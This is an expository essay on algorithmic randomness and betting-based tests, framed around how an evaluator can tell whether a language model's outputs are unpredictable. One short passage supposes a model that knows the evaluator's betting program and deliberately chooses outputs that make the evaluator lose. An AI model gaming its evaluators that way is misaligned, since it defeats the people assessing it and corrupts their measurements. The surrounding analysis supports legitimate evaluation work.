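The easiest way to see the difference between computable and Martin-Löf randomness is to construct a sequence that is computably random but not Martin-Löf random. We go through the list of all programs, considering a new one each time the sequence doubles in length. If the program is a betting strategy that always produces a next bet, we add it to a second list. We give each strategy on this list a fixed weight, small enough that the first adds at most 1/2 to the weighted total of all their capital when it joins, the second at most 1/4, and so on.

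Because the bets are fair, the average of this total over the two next flips equals its present value, so at least one of the flips doesn't raise it. We choose that flip and repeat. The total never exceeds one, so each strategy's capital stays below a fixed limit. The list eventually includes every strategy that always specifies its next bet, so the sequence is computably random.

But the sequence is extremely compressible. The construction considers only 20 programs in the first million flips, so those flips depend on 20 yes-or-no answers about which programs belong on the list. A short program that contains these answers and the number of flips can print all one million. By the Levin–Schnorr theorem, the sequence isn't Martin-Löf random.

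A bettor who doesn't know the 20 answers could split their money equally among the roughly one million possible combinations. The share on the right combination doubles with every flip and soon makes up for everything lost on the others. However, many wrong combinations add a program that never halts to the watch list, and then the bettor never finishes calculating the next flip. The bettor can't distinguish these calculations from slow ones, so they don't know what to bet.

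In *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?*, Petrović (2026) gives a version of this argument that also covers strategies that may hang. If a strategy hangs after some continuation of the sequence, the construction follows that continuation, and the strategy never bets again. An imaginary bettor must also guess the continuation. Guessing one that is s flips long reduces the bettor's capital by a factor of 2²ˢ⁺¹, but a correct guess determines 2s + 2 flips, so the capital still doubles with each program.

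Sequences that are computably random but not Martin-Löf random are unusual. Bienvenu and colleagues cite a theorem by Nies, Stephan and Terwijn that any such sequence can be used to compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function.

### Schnorr's criticism

Schnorr thought Martin-Löf's definition was too strict because it counts winnings that no one could collect. He proposed computable randomness and Schnorr randomness as replacements. Buss and Minnes, in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Randomness*, write that researchers increasingly see his criticism as a serious problem for the view that Martin-Löf randomness is the best model of randomness.

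Martin-Löf's definition has remained the standard largely because it is convenient. Definitions based on tests, betting and compression are all equivalent to it. It also has a universal strategy, a weighted sum of all the strategies it allows, which wins whenever any of them does. Programs that always name their next bet have no universal strategy. Given any such program, we can build a sequence by choosing each flip so that the program's capital doesn't rise. That program never wins on the sequence, but another one does.

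These are good reasons for a mathematician to prefer Martin-Löf's definition, but they don't help an evaluator who wants to bet on a model's next output. For that purpose, I think Schnorr was right to require computable strategies, which are already a broad class because they have no time limit.

### Betting on the flips in any order

One way to answer Schnorr would be to show that bettors with more freedom can detect every failure of Martin-Löf randomness using bets they can actually place. Suppose each flip is in a sealed envelope. A bettor may open the envelopes in any order, choosing the next one based on what they have seen, and may open some without betting. A sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random if no computable strategy of this kind wins on it. The term is named after Andrei Kolmogorov and Donald Loveland, who independently had the idea of choosing flips out of order.

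Every Martin-Löf random sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random. For decades, nobody knew whether the converse was true, and in 2009 *Separations of non-monotonic randomness notions* called this one of the major open problems in the field. If the two notions were the same, Schnorr's criticism would be much weaker, but most researchers expected them to differ.

Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness is at least close to Martin-Löf randomness. Merkle, Miller and colleagues showed in *Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness and stochasticity* that if a computable rule splits a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence into two halves, such as the odd and even positions, at least one half is Martin-Löf random. In the other direction, Petrović (2022) showed in *Betting strategies with bounded splits* that no two strategies can together win on every sequence that fails Martin-Löf's definition if both end up betting on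 nearly all the positions.

In a November 2026 preprint, *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, Liu and Meng (2026) argue that Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness is strictly weaker than Martin-Löf randomness, which would settle the question. Their proof relies on a difference between checking a pattern and betting on it. If three hidden coin flips are fair except that the number of heads must be even, anyone who sees all three can check the requirement. A bettor who knows that the three flips belong together can look at two without betting and then double their money on the third. But a bettor who doesn't know which flips belong together can't tell that the third is a sure bet until they have seen it.

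Liu and Meng hide many such requirements in a sequence by dividing part of it into separate blocks and making each block satisfy r equations. The equations involve r² positions, which come from a pool of r⁸. If r = 1,000, a block has a million positions in a pool of 10²⁴, and the construction selects its system of equations from a list of 10⁷² candidates. A fair coin satisfies a thousand independent equations with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A test can therefore accept any sequence that satisfies at least one of the 10⁷² candidate systems, without identifying the one actually used, and a fair coin would still pass with probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁰.

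A bettor needs to know which flips the equations determine. One who leaves a fixed share of the pool unopened will usually never reach such a flip. One who opens the whole pool must reach some, but has to bet on them when they come up. Each position belongs to at most a fraction 2/r⁶ of the candidate blocks, so the bettor can't concentrate on the right ones. Liu and Meng first scale down each strategy's stakes so that a winning strategy still wins. They then show that, averaged over the candidates, the fractions of capital that the strategy stakes on a block add up to no more than about 1.4/r². Because r grows quickly from block to block, the bettor's total gain from all the equations stays finite, and all other flips are fair.

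They take responsibility for the proof, which they developed with help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Most specialists expected this result, but it is very new, so the question shouldn't be considered settled until others have checked the proof.

Even if the proof is right, betting out of order largely answers Schnorr's criticism. A month earlier, Petrović had shown that for every sequence that isn't Martin-Löf random, at least one of the same two computable strategies wins on a rewritten version of the sequence. In the rewritten version, the position of each flip depends on all the flips before it. The first flip goes in position 1. The second goes in position 2 if the first was 0 and in position 3 if it was 1, the third goes somewhere in positions 4 to 7, and so on. The unused positions can hold anything. Petrović also proved that no computable rewriting of this sort works for partial computable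 strategies that bet in the usual order. Both his result and Liu and Meng's can be true, because his strategies bet on the rewritten sequence and theirs bet on the original.

### Strategies that toss coins

Buss and Minnes tried a different answer to Schnorr. Their bettor sees the flips in order but may use chance to decide whether to bet. At each step, a program computes a probability and a stake. The bettor places the bet with that probability, and otherwise waits while the program computes again. The next flip stays hidden until the bettor bets on it, so a bettor can wait forever.

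The sequences that withstand all randomized betting strategies depend on the definition of winning. If winning means that capital goes to infinity with probability one, they are exactly the partial computably random sequences. If the strategy must also be certain to bet again eventually, whatever the sequence, they are the computably random sequences. If winning only requires expected capital to grow without limit, with capital counted as zero when the strategy waits forever, they are the Martin-Löf random sequences.

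Martin-Löf randomness can therefore be defined in terms of bets that people can place, but the winnings are averaged over the bettor's own coin tosses. Such averages can mislead for the same reason as they did for evaluators who staked too much. In the sequence built against the watch list, a bettor could toss a coin for each of the 20 answers. About one bettor in a million would guess them all and double their money a million times. This makes the average astronomical, although nearly everyone else is broke or stuck, and the lucky bettor will almost certainly guess wrong later. Buss and Minnes claim only to have partially addressed Schnorr's criticism.

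Bienvenu and colleagues set a more natural requirement, that a bettor who tosses coins must have a positive probability of actually getting rich. Coin tosses usually make no difference in computability theory, because if a program that tosses coins has a positive probability of producing a particular infinite sequence, a program without coins can produce it too. But a bettor's coin tosses can lead to a different strategy each time, and only some of these strategies need to get rich. Bienvenu and colleagues constructed a sequence on which every deterministic strategy fails, including those that may hang, but a coin-tossing strategy has a positive probability of getting rich.

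This doesn't contradict Buss and Minnes. If a coin-tossing strategy almost never hangs, one can compute its average capital over all possible tosses, and this average is the capital of an ordinary computable strategy. Coin tosses help only when the strategy hangs more often, because then nobody can tell which tosses lead to a bet, so nobody can compute the average.

Bienvenu and colleagues show that a sequence can withstand every coin-tossing betting strategy and still fail Martin-Löf's definition of randomness. Here, a sequence withstands a strategy if the strategy has probability zero of both always naming its next bet and getting rich by betting on the sequence.

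### How fast the capital can grow

All these definitions treat a sequence as either random or not, so they put a coin with 50.1 percent heads in the same category as a string of zeros. Effective dimension, which the computer scientist Jack Lutz introduced around 2000, is a graded alternative. For a sequence X, it is

dim(X) = lim inf K(first n bits of X)/n,

which is roughly the number of bits of incompressible information per flip. It lies between 0 and 1. In betting terms, 1 − dim(X) is the highest rate, in doublings per flip, that a bettor's capital can keep reaching, where the bettor may use any strategy in Martin-Löf's class.

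For independent flips, this agrees with Kelly's calculation. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time almost surely produces a sequence of dimension 0.971, and the best growth rate is one minus the dimension, or 0.029. GPT-4o answered heads 85 percent of the time in the experiment by Jang, Kim and Lee, which would give a dimension of 0.61 if its answers were independent and continued forever. A sequence in which every second flip is fair and the others are always tails has dimension 0.5.

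A sequence of dimension 1 need not be random. Take a sequence of fair flips and change those in positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on to tails. A bettor who knows this can double their money 20 times in the first million flips, multiplying it by about a million, and their winnings can keep growing without limit. But their average growth rate per flip approaches zero. Ville's sequence is similar for a bettor who always stakes one unit on tails, because the lead of tails over heads becomes a negligible share of the flips.

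Effective dimension has the same weakness as Martin-Löf randomness, because the best strategy may be one that nobody can carry out. The sequence built against the watch list has dimension 0, as if it were almost completely predictable, although no program that always names its next bet can win unlimited money on it. If the definition allows only such programs, the sequence's dimension becomes 1. A rate that a real bettor could sustain forever therefore gives only an upper limit on the dimension, and the true value could be much lower.

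### Odds that change with the context

A language model gives each token a new probability depending on the text so far, so a single coin is rarely a suitable baseline for its outputs. Vovk and Shen define randomness relative to a series of forecasts instead. Before each outcome yₙ, which is 0 or 1, a forecaster announces a probability pₙ that it will be 1, and a bettor can bet at the corresponding odds. If the bettor would hold V₁ after a 1 and V₀ after a 0, their present capital must equal

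pₙV₁ + (1 − pₙ)V₀.

Each bet is fair in the usual sense, but its price changes every round. Vovk and Shen call a record of forecasts and outcomes unpredictable if no strategy wins unlimited money on it. They again allow strategies whose capital one can only estimate from below.

The definition uses only the forecasts the forecaster actually made, not those they would have made had events gone differently. Vovk and Shen compare it with a more traditional definition, which requires that some complete probability model agree with all the forecasts and make the outcomes look typical. Their main theorem is that exactly the same records satisfy both definitions. If the forecasts come from a computable rule applied to past outcomes, both definitions reduce to Martin-Löf randomness for that rule.

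The bettor must not see forecasts early, because a forecast can reveal the outcomes before it. In one of Vovk and Shen's examples, the first outcome has a probability of one half of being 1, and each later outcome has a two-thirds chance of repeating the one before. The forecast for the second outcome is therefore 2/3 if the first was 1 and 1/3 if it was 0. Someone who had all the forecasts in advance could work out every outcome. A bettor who sees each forecast only when it is due learns nothing from it, because they already know the previous outcome. A file of a language model's token probabilities can likewise reveal the text that the model went on to write, so an evaluator who bets at those probabilities should see only the ones up to the current token.

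Vovk and Shen's forecaster may also use information other than past outcomes, and their definition still works if the bettor sees some of it. For a language model, this information could include the prompt.

Persiau and colleagues let the forecaster announce a range of probabilities, which Shafer suggested as a way to ignore tiny biases. If the range is 0 to 1, nobody can win on any sequence, so we can ask what the smallest fixed range is that protects the forecaster. For several definitions of randomness, every sequence has such a range, though in some cases the forecaster is safe only with a slightly wider one.

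Suppose a coin has a one-third chance of heads on odd flips and a two-thirds chance on even flips. A forecaster who must quote the same range of probabilities for heads every time needs a range at least as wide as 1/3 to 2/3, because a bettor could profit from anything narrower by backing tails on odd flips or heads on even ones. If the forecaster can change the quote from flip to flip, a single probability is enough each time. The width of the fixed range therefore shows how much precision the forecaster loses by ignoring the context. For Gemma 4's choices in matching pennies, a forecaster who ignored the order of the options would need the full range from 0 to 1.

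## Can the output of a computer program be unpredictable?

A language model is a computer program. An evaluator who can rerun it exactly, with the same seed, knows every bit in advance and can double their capital on each bet at even odds. If the model kept writing forever, its output would therefore fail even Schnorr randomness, the weakest of the four standard definitions. Yet programs routinely generate encryption keys that nobody can guess in practice.

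*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) defines an AI system as a computable function of an input and a string of random numbers. If a pseudorandom generator such as the Mersenne Twister supplies those numbers, the system's output, including its apparent randomness, is a computable function of the input and the seed.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that every computable sequence has a perfect predictor barely longer than the shortest program that generates the sequence. The predictor contains that program, runs it, and reports the next bit. An evaluator could use this predictor to win every bet on the sequence, but only if they have the right program.

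### A losing sequence for every bettor

The earlier method of defeating a betting strategy chooses each flip so that the strategy's capital doesn't rise. If the strategy is computable, so is the resulting sequence. The program that generates it is the strategy plus a few lines that output the side with the smaller stake, or heads if the stakes are equal.

The resulting sequence can look very simple. Suppose an evaluator estimates the probability of heads from past flips as (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). Heads and tails start out equally likely, and the construction outputs heads when there is a tie. The evaluator then gives heads a probability of 2/3, so the next output is tails, which restores the tie. The sequence alternates forever, and the evaluator slowly loses everything, while a bettor who always expects a switch wins every time after the first flip.

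The construction needs to compare stakes exactly, which a program can't always do if the stakes have infinitely many digits. This isn't a serious problem for betting strategies because, as Bienvenu and colleagues note, any computable strategy has a counterpart that uses only fractions and wins on all the same sequences. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) avoids exact comparisons by estimating the forecaster's probability to within 1/8 and outputting the bit that seems less likely. The forecaster then never assigns a probability above 5/8 to the actual output, so their log loss is at least 0.68 bits per output, while someone who knows the sequence has none. A bettor could still make money at even odds with a forecast of 5/8, but if the permitted error halves at every step, the bettor's capital never exceeds 1.6 units.

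The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. According to the reconstruction in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Putnam wanted a method of prediction that a computer could carry out and that would eventually detect every computable pattern. No method can do both, because no single computable strategy wins on every computable sequence, even though for each sequence there is some computable strategy that wins.

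An evaluator can still cover many possibilities by dividing their capital. According to Sterkenburg, the log loss of a mixture of forecasters exceeds that of any member by at most −log w, where w is that member's initial weight. An evaluator who splits one unit equally among 1,000 candidate models therefore ends up with at least a thousandth of what the best candidate would have produced from the whole unit. This works for any list that a program can print, but no program can print a list of all and only the strategies that always produce a next bet.

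Predicting more of the possible sequences also takes a longer program. Legg proves that a predictor that eventually learns to predict every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits must be roughly n bits long. Predictors of about this length exist, but his construction requires knowing how many of those programs keep printing forever, which no general method can determine. A large model can still be easy to predict. In the 70/30 experiment, the rule "always A" was enough to predict GPT-4o.

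A model that had the evaluator's betting program and enough time to run it could also use the losing-sequence construction deliberately, choosing outputs that make the evaluator lose. If the evaluator's program chose its bets by running that model, neither program would finish, because each would need the other's result first.

### Bettors with limited time

Legg points out that his results also hold when programs have limited time, since reversing a prediction takes almost no computation. Any bettor with a time limit therefore loses on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate than the bets take to compute. Cryptographers, however, want a fast generator whose output is unpredictable even to bettors with vastly more time.

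To define pseudorandomness exactly, suppose that a generator expands a random seed of k bits into n bits, and take any program that reads n bits and either raises an alarm or doesn't. The program's advantage is

|Pr(alarm on the generator's output) − Pr(alarm on n fair coin flips)|,

where the first probability is over the choice of seed. The generator is pseudorandom if every feasible program has a negligible advantage. In the theory, "feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k, and "negligible" means that the advantage eventually falls below one divided by any polynomial in k.

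This definition limits what a feasible bettor can win. Suppose a feasible program bets on the n bits at even odds and raises an alarm if its capital reaches 20 times the starting amount. On fair coin flips, Ville's inequality limits the chance of an alarm to 5 percent. On pseudorandom output, the chance can be only negligibly higher, because otherwise the program would have a noticeable advantage in telling the output from fair flips. So a feasible evaluator without the seed does essentially no better than against a fair coin, although the output isn't algorithmically random.

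### From a failed test to a winning bet

The next-bit test is closer to betting. A generator passes if no feasible program can guess any bit from the bits before it with a probability noticeably above one half. In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that a generator that passes this test passes every feasible test, even though other tests can read the whole string and look for any kind of pattern.

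Suppose a test has advantage ε on strings of n bits. Consider a series of mixed strings, in which the first i bits come from the generator and the rest are coin flips. As i goes from 0 to n, the test's alarm rate changes by ε in total, so at some step it changes by at least ε/n. To predict the bit at that position, a program takes the generator's bits before it, adds a random guess for the next bit, fills the rest with coin flips, and runs the test. If the generator's bit makes alarms more likely at that step, the program keeps its guess when the test raises an alarm and reverses it otherwise. If the generator's bit makes alarms less likely, the program does the opposite. In both cases, it is right with a probability of at least 1/2 + ε/n.

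The factor of n can be large. Suppose strings are a million bits long, and a test raises an alarm on 5 percent of fair strings and 15 percent of a generator's strings. Despite this obvious difference, Yao's argument guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.00001 percent of the time at one position. This matters a great deal for a particular generator and a particular computer, although it doesn't matter in the theory, where a noticeable advantage divided by a polynomial is still noticeable.

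A bettor can avoid most of this loss by betting on every bit. Before each bit, they estimate how likely the test is to raise an alarm if the remaining bits are coin flips, and they stake so that their capital stays proportional to this chance. They start with one unit when the chance is 5 percent, so they finish with 20 units if the test raises an alarm and nothing if it doesn't. On the generator's strings, this gives them an average of three units. To estimate the chance, they have to run the test on many random completions of the string at every step, which is slow but feasible. Errors in the estimates reduce the average a little.

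Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Arguments that a specific generator is unpredictable assume that some other problem is hard to solve. For example, anyone who could predict the generator that Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali designed in the 1980s could also solve the discrete logarithm problem, which no known method solves quickly on ordinary computers. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) lists whether secure cryptography is possible among the unresolved questions of computer science.

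They connect it to a practical version of Kolmogorov complexity, the problem of deciding whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string within t steps. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, this is computable, because one can run every program of at most s bits for t steps. But there may be no fast way to decide it. A fast method would break every pseudorandom generator, because the generator and its seed form a short, fast program for the output, while long strings of coin flips almost never have one.

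### A 256-bit seed

Suppose a model's coin flips come from a known generator with a random 256-bit seed. An evaluator who doesn't know the seed divides one unit of money equally among all 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds and bets each share on the flips that its seed would produce. The correct seed's share doubles with every flip, so after n flips it is worth 2ⁿ⁻²⁵⁶.

For most of the first 256 flips, the evaluator's total capital stays close to one unit, because the gains on the seeds that still fit the record offset the losses on the others. After 260 flips, the right seed's share alone is worth 16 units. After 261 it is worth 32, which is enough to reject the fair-coin baseline at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. From then on, the evaluator's capital nearly doubles with each flip.

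The strategy is computable but would take far too long to run. There are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them per second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. If the seed were only 32 bits long, a computer that tried a million per second would finish in a little over an hour, and the evaluator could make a profit after about 33 flips.

The same calculation applies to text if the evaluator has the model's weights and the model's probabilities set the betting odds. A token with a probability of 1/4 then counts as two bits, and the evaluator starts to profit when the text's total log loss under the model exceeds 256 bits.

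### Generators that fail

A generator can pass many statistical tests and still be easy to predict. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last by the rule

next = (a × last + c) mod m.

Anyone who knows a, c and m can use one number to compute all the later ones. But *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that such a generator passes BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, if its internal state has 88 bits.

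NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical computing, uses a permuted congruential generator by default, which updates a hidden state by the same rule but scrambles the state before printing part of it. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict small generators of this type. They tested the transformers on sequences whose values of a and c weren't in the training data. With a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs, the predictions were nearly perfect after 128 numbers. For a simpler generator that printed only the top bit of a 16-bit state, the network reached 95 percent accuracy by the 256th bit. Tao and Barkeshli placed no bets, but at even odds this accuracy would let a bettor's capital grow by 0.71 doublings per bit.

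Trying every possibility would require less data but more computation. With a 16-bit state, there are about 2⁴⁵ combinations of a, c and starting state. A bettor who spread their capital over all of them would make a profit after six 8-bit numbers, because these contain 48 bits, more than the 45 needed to specify a combination. Tao and Barkeshli estimate that the computation for this search grows as m²·⁵, compared with about m⁰·⁵³ for their trained networks at the sizes they tested.

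The networks needed about ½√m numbers before they predicted well, which is 128 when m is 2¹⁶ and 1,024 when m is 2²², the largest size tested. NumPy's version has a 128-bit state, so if the pattern continued, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers. That doesn't make the generator secure, since it wasn't designed for cryptography and other researchers have published attacks that work when the attacker knows a and m.

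Even at temperature 0, without random sampling, a model could, in principle, write numbers that an outsider would find hard to predict. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) gives mathematical constructions of transformers that carry out a linear congruential generator and the Mersenne Twister. The constructions don't show that ordinary training produces such a model.

### Sampling from physical randomness

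An operator could instead draw tokens using a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, which has no seed to find. Suzuki and Wang prove that the probabilities of such a system's outputs are still computable, so an evaluator who has the weights can calculate the distribution as precisely as they like. But if the source is truly random, the evaluator cannot compute which token will be drawn next.

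Suppose this evaluator bets according to the true probabilities r, while a rival starts with the same capital and bets according to some other forecast q. The ratio of the rival's capital to the evaluator's is the product of q/r over the outputs so far, and its expected next value never exceeds its present value. Ville's inequality therefore implies that the chance of the rival ever having 20 times the evaluator's capital is at most 5 percent, however powerful the rival's computer is.

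The growth rate D(r‖p) from Kelly's argument, where p is the baseline, is therefore a limit that nobody can exceed in the long run.

An evaluator with less information earns less from betting. Suwandi gives an example with two outputs, where the first is a fair bit and the second repeats it. A forecaster who remembers the first output predicts the second perfectly. One who has discarded it incurs an extra bit of log loss, equivalent to missing one doubling in betting, and further training cannot remove this loss.

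### What a claim of unpredictability must specify

Whether a model's flips are predictable can depend on how the operator produces them, even if the model always gives heads and tails equal probability. The table shows how fast the money of evaluators who have the weights grows in the long run when they bet at even odds, measured in doublings per flip.

| Source of the flips | Knows the seed | No seed, unlimited computing | No seed, feasible computing |
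|---|---|---|---|
| Physical randomness | There is no seed | 0 | 0 |
| Secure generator, 256-bit seed | 1 | 1, after about 256 flips | Practically 0 |
| Known generator, 32-bit seed | 1 | 1, after about 32 flips | 1, after about 32 flips |

The claim that no computable strategy can win is false for both seeded systems. A more useful claim would cover an evaluator who has the weights but not the seed, has seen 10,000 earlier flips and has one day on a specified computer. This evaluator would have at most a 5.1 percent chance of turning one unit into 20 by betting at even odds. The limit would be 5 percent if the flips were truly random, and the extra 0.1 percentage points allow for a small advantage over the generator.

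Failed bets alone can't prove that a program's output is unpredictable. For a seeded system, the claim also depends on an unproven assumption about the generator, and it can become false without any change to the model, for example if the seed leaks or someone finds a faster way to predict the generator.

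## How much can a finite record of outputs show?

An evaluator who multiplies their capital by 1,000 has strong evidence against the baseline odds. One who fails to make money has learned only that the strategies they tried didn't win on this record. They might have won with a different strategy or a longer record.

No finite record can establish whether a model's outputs are algorithmically random, because the definition applies to infinite sequences and every finite record is the start of both random and non-random ones. If a record of a million flips is followed by nothing but heads, the whole sequence is computable, because a program can store the million flips and then print heads forever. If the same record is followed by a Martin-Löf random sequence, the whole sequence is Martin-Löf random, because adding finitely many flips at the start doesn't help any strategy win unlimited money.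 A finite record can only support claims about particular strategies, and how strong those claims are depends on the number of flips and how many strategies the evaluator had to search.

### Flips needed to detect a bias

To reject a fair coin at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, an evaluator must multiply their capital by 20, which is 4.32 bits of growth. If heads comes up with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ is small and the evaluator knows it, their capital grows by about 2δ²/ln 2 bits per flip. The evaluator therefore needs roughly 1.5/δ² flips, so halving the bias quadruples the number of flips needed.

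| Share of heads | Growth per flip, in bits | Flips needed if the bias is known | If the bias is unknown | If the right strategy is one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.39 | 11 | 19 | 37 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 36 | 71 | 120 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 149 | 330 | 490 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 600 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 51% | 0.00029 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

The top row corresponds to GPT-4o's coin flips. An evaluator could detect that bias by hand in an afternoon, but would need an automated test to detect the bias of a coin that lands on one side 51 percent of the time, even if they knew what to look for.

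A better test can't reduce the figures for a known bias by much. Orabona (2026), in *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs*, cites a proof that any test with a false-alarm rate of α that continues until it rejects needs an average of at least ln(1/α)/g observations, where g is the best possible growth rate in natural logarithms. For a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time and α = 0.05, that is 149 flips. A test can finish sooner on average only if it sometimes stops without rejecting.

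Individual runs can take much longer or shorter than the average. Polson and colleagues prove that when the evaluator bets on the true probabilities, the time to reach a capital of b grows in proportion to log b, while its typical variation grows no faster than √(log b). Stricter tests, which require a larger b, therefore take longer, but their length varies less in proportion to the average, which makes it easier to plan for.

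### The price of searching

If an evaluator splits their capital equally among 1,000 strategies, the right one must multiply its share by 1,000, a gain of about 10 bits, before it can show an overall profit. This takes 343 flips on a 60 percent coin but only 26 on an 85 percent coin. With a million strategies, the required gain is about 20 bits, just twice as much as with a thousand.

The shares can be unequal, and the list of strategies can be infinite. If strategy number k gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), all the shares add up to one. The thousandth strategy then starts with about a millionth of the money, which lowers its final winnings by about 20 bits on a log scale compared with starting with all of it. The evaluator must fix the order before seeing the outputs, or they could put the most successful strategy first.

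At even odds, however, a strategy can at most double its money on each flip, a gain of one bit. A strategy that starts with 2⁻³⁰⁰ of the bettor's money therefore can't earn the bettor a profit within 300 flips, even if it predicts every one. The bettor who guessed 256-bit seeds had this problem, and so does anyone who divides their money among a very large class of strategies but has only a short record.

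Searching for a revealing prompt is a little different because each call to the model tests only one prompt. Sandoval and colleagues prove that their selection rule has the same average waiting time as knowing the most informative source from the start, but only in the limit as the false-alarm rate goes to zero. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, calls that test uninformative prompts can still be a large part of the total.

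### Betting without knowing the bias

Often an evaluator suspects that a model favours one answer but doesn't know which one or by how much. A standard solution is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, named after two information theorists, which forecasts heads with probability

(heads so far + 1/2)/(flips so far + 1).

This is equivalent to dividing the starting capital among all possible biases and betting each share as if that bias were the true one. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) gives the weights as proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the probability of heads, so strongly biased coins get somewhat more than an equal share.

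For the five flips in the first example (heads, heads, tails, heads, heads), the forecasts for heads are 0.5, 0.75, 0.83, 0.63 and 0.7. The evaluator starts with 1 and has 1, 1.5, 0.5, 0.63 and 0.88 after each successive flip. The evaluator who always bet half their money on heads finished with 2.53, but would have done very badly if the model had favoured tails.

According to *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011), the estimator's excess log loss is at most (2 + log₂ n)/(2n) bits per flip, or ½ log₂ n + 1 bits in total. For a 60 percent coin, the evaluator therefore needs n to satisfy

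0.029n = 4.32 + ½ log₂ n + 1,

which gives about 330 flips instead of 149. The fourth column of the table comes from the same calculation. This is a cautious figure, because the actual loss is usually somewhat smaller than the bound.

A bet isn't fair if the evaluator chooses it after the flips by finding the bias that best fits the record. For the five flips, the best fit is 80 percent heads, and a bet on that bias would have earned 2.62 units. But under a fair coin, the average of this score over all possible records of five flips is 3.51. Dividing by 3.51 makes the bet fair and leaves 0.75 units, but the divisor depends on the number of flips, so the evaluator must choose that number in advance. Polson and colleagues show that codes designed this way generally fail to give valid bets at every stopping time, while codes that predict one symbol after another succeed.

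Orabona shows that, for extremely small biases, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator can need arbitrarily many times more observations than a strategy that concentrates its capital on small stakes. The penalty for not knowing the bias can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of 1/β, where β measures the ideal stake, and he proves that no valid test can do better across a whole range of small biases. These results describe a limit in which fixed penalties stop mattering, so they don't imply that the small-stakes strategy would detect the bias of a 51 percent coin sooner in a test at the 5 percent level.

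### Patterns in recent outputs

GPT-4's strictly alternating coin flips have no overall bias, so betting on the overall share of heads is useless. An evaluator who started with 1 unit and bet using the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator would have 0.18 units left after 20 such flips. To profit, the evaluator needs to consider what came just before each flip.

Context-tree weighting does this systematically. It represents each possible theory of the model as a tree in which each level of branching looks one flip further back. One tree might have a single forecast for every flip, another might have separate forecasts after heads and after tails, and a third might also split the flips after tails according to the flip before that. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five flips.

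The method bets on all of them together. Let s be a context, such as "the last flip was tails". Let P_KT(s) be the probability that a Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives to all the flips that followed s, and let Hs and Ts be the longer contexts in which heads or tails came before s. The method calculates

P(s) = ½ P_KT(s) + ½ P(Hs) × P(Ts),

starting from the longest contexts and ending with the empty one. In betting terms, half the money in each context assumes that nothing earlier matters, and the other half assumes that the previous flip does. Simpler trees therefore get larger shares. According to Ng and Ciletti, in *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, the work per flip is only proportional to the maximum depth, although the number of trees grows doubly exponentially.

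Suppose an evaluator uses trees of depth one on the 20 alternating flips and bets nothing on the first. They bet half their capital without considering the previous flip, and lose nearly all of it. They bet the other half using the results that followed heads and tails earlier in the record. These bets soon favor tails after heads and heads after tails, and this half grows to about 8,600 units. Betting on a fixed 75 percent chance of a switch would have earned only 2,200 units, even though the evaluator didn't suspect alternation in advance.

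More complicated patterns take more outputs to detect. For a source with S contexts, Ng and Ciletti bound the expected excess log loss over T outputs by (S/2) log₂ T + 2S − 1 bits, which is about 13 bits for two contexts and 1,000 flips. Suppose instead that each flip copies the one ten places earlier with probability 75 percent. An evaluator who had this rule on their list could multiply their capital by 20 in about 23 flips after the first ten, plus the flips needed to make up for splitting their capital among the rules on the list. Context-tree weighting has to learn the rule separately in all 1,024 contexts of length ten, and the bound guarantees the same profit only after tens of thousands of flips. The rule is simple to state in English but complicated as a tree, so the number of outputs needed to find a pattern depends on how the evaluator describes it.

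### What a failure to win can support

Failure to win limits how well the tested strategies can work, though it can't show that outputs are unpredictable. Suppose an evaluator's rule for guessing the next flip is right 5,050 times out of 10,000. If its chance of being right is the same each time, an ordinary 95 percent upper limit on that chance is 51.3 percent. Betting on the rule's guesses at even odds therefore can't be expected to yield more than about 0.0005 bits per flip, or one doubling of capital in 2,000 flips.

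An evaluator can also get such limits by betting, keeping a separate account for each possible accuracy of the rule. If an account reaches 20 units, they rule out that accuracy. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever ruling out the true value is at most 5 percent, so the remaining values form a confidence interval that stays valid however long the evaluator watches. This interval is wider than an ordinary two-sided one. After 10,000 flips, the main terms of Orabona's formula give a margin of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary interval, and the formula leaves out some smaller effects that would widen the margin further.

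The evaluator can make similar claims about many rules at once. With 1,000 rules instead of one, dividing the 5 percent error rate equally among them raises the upper limit on each rule's accuracy from 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points above its observed accuracy. If the evaluator splits their money among the rules, the final total also limits what each rule could have won. For example, if they split one unit equally among 1,000 rules and end up with half a unit, no rule could have turned a full unit into more than 500.

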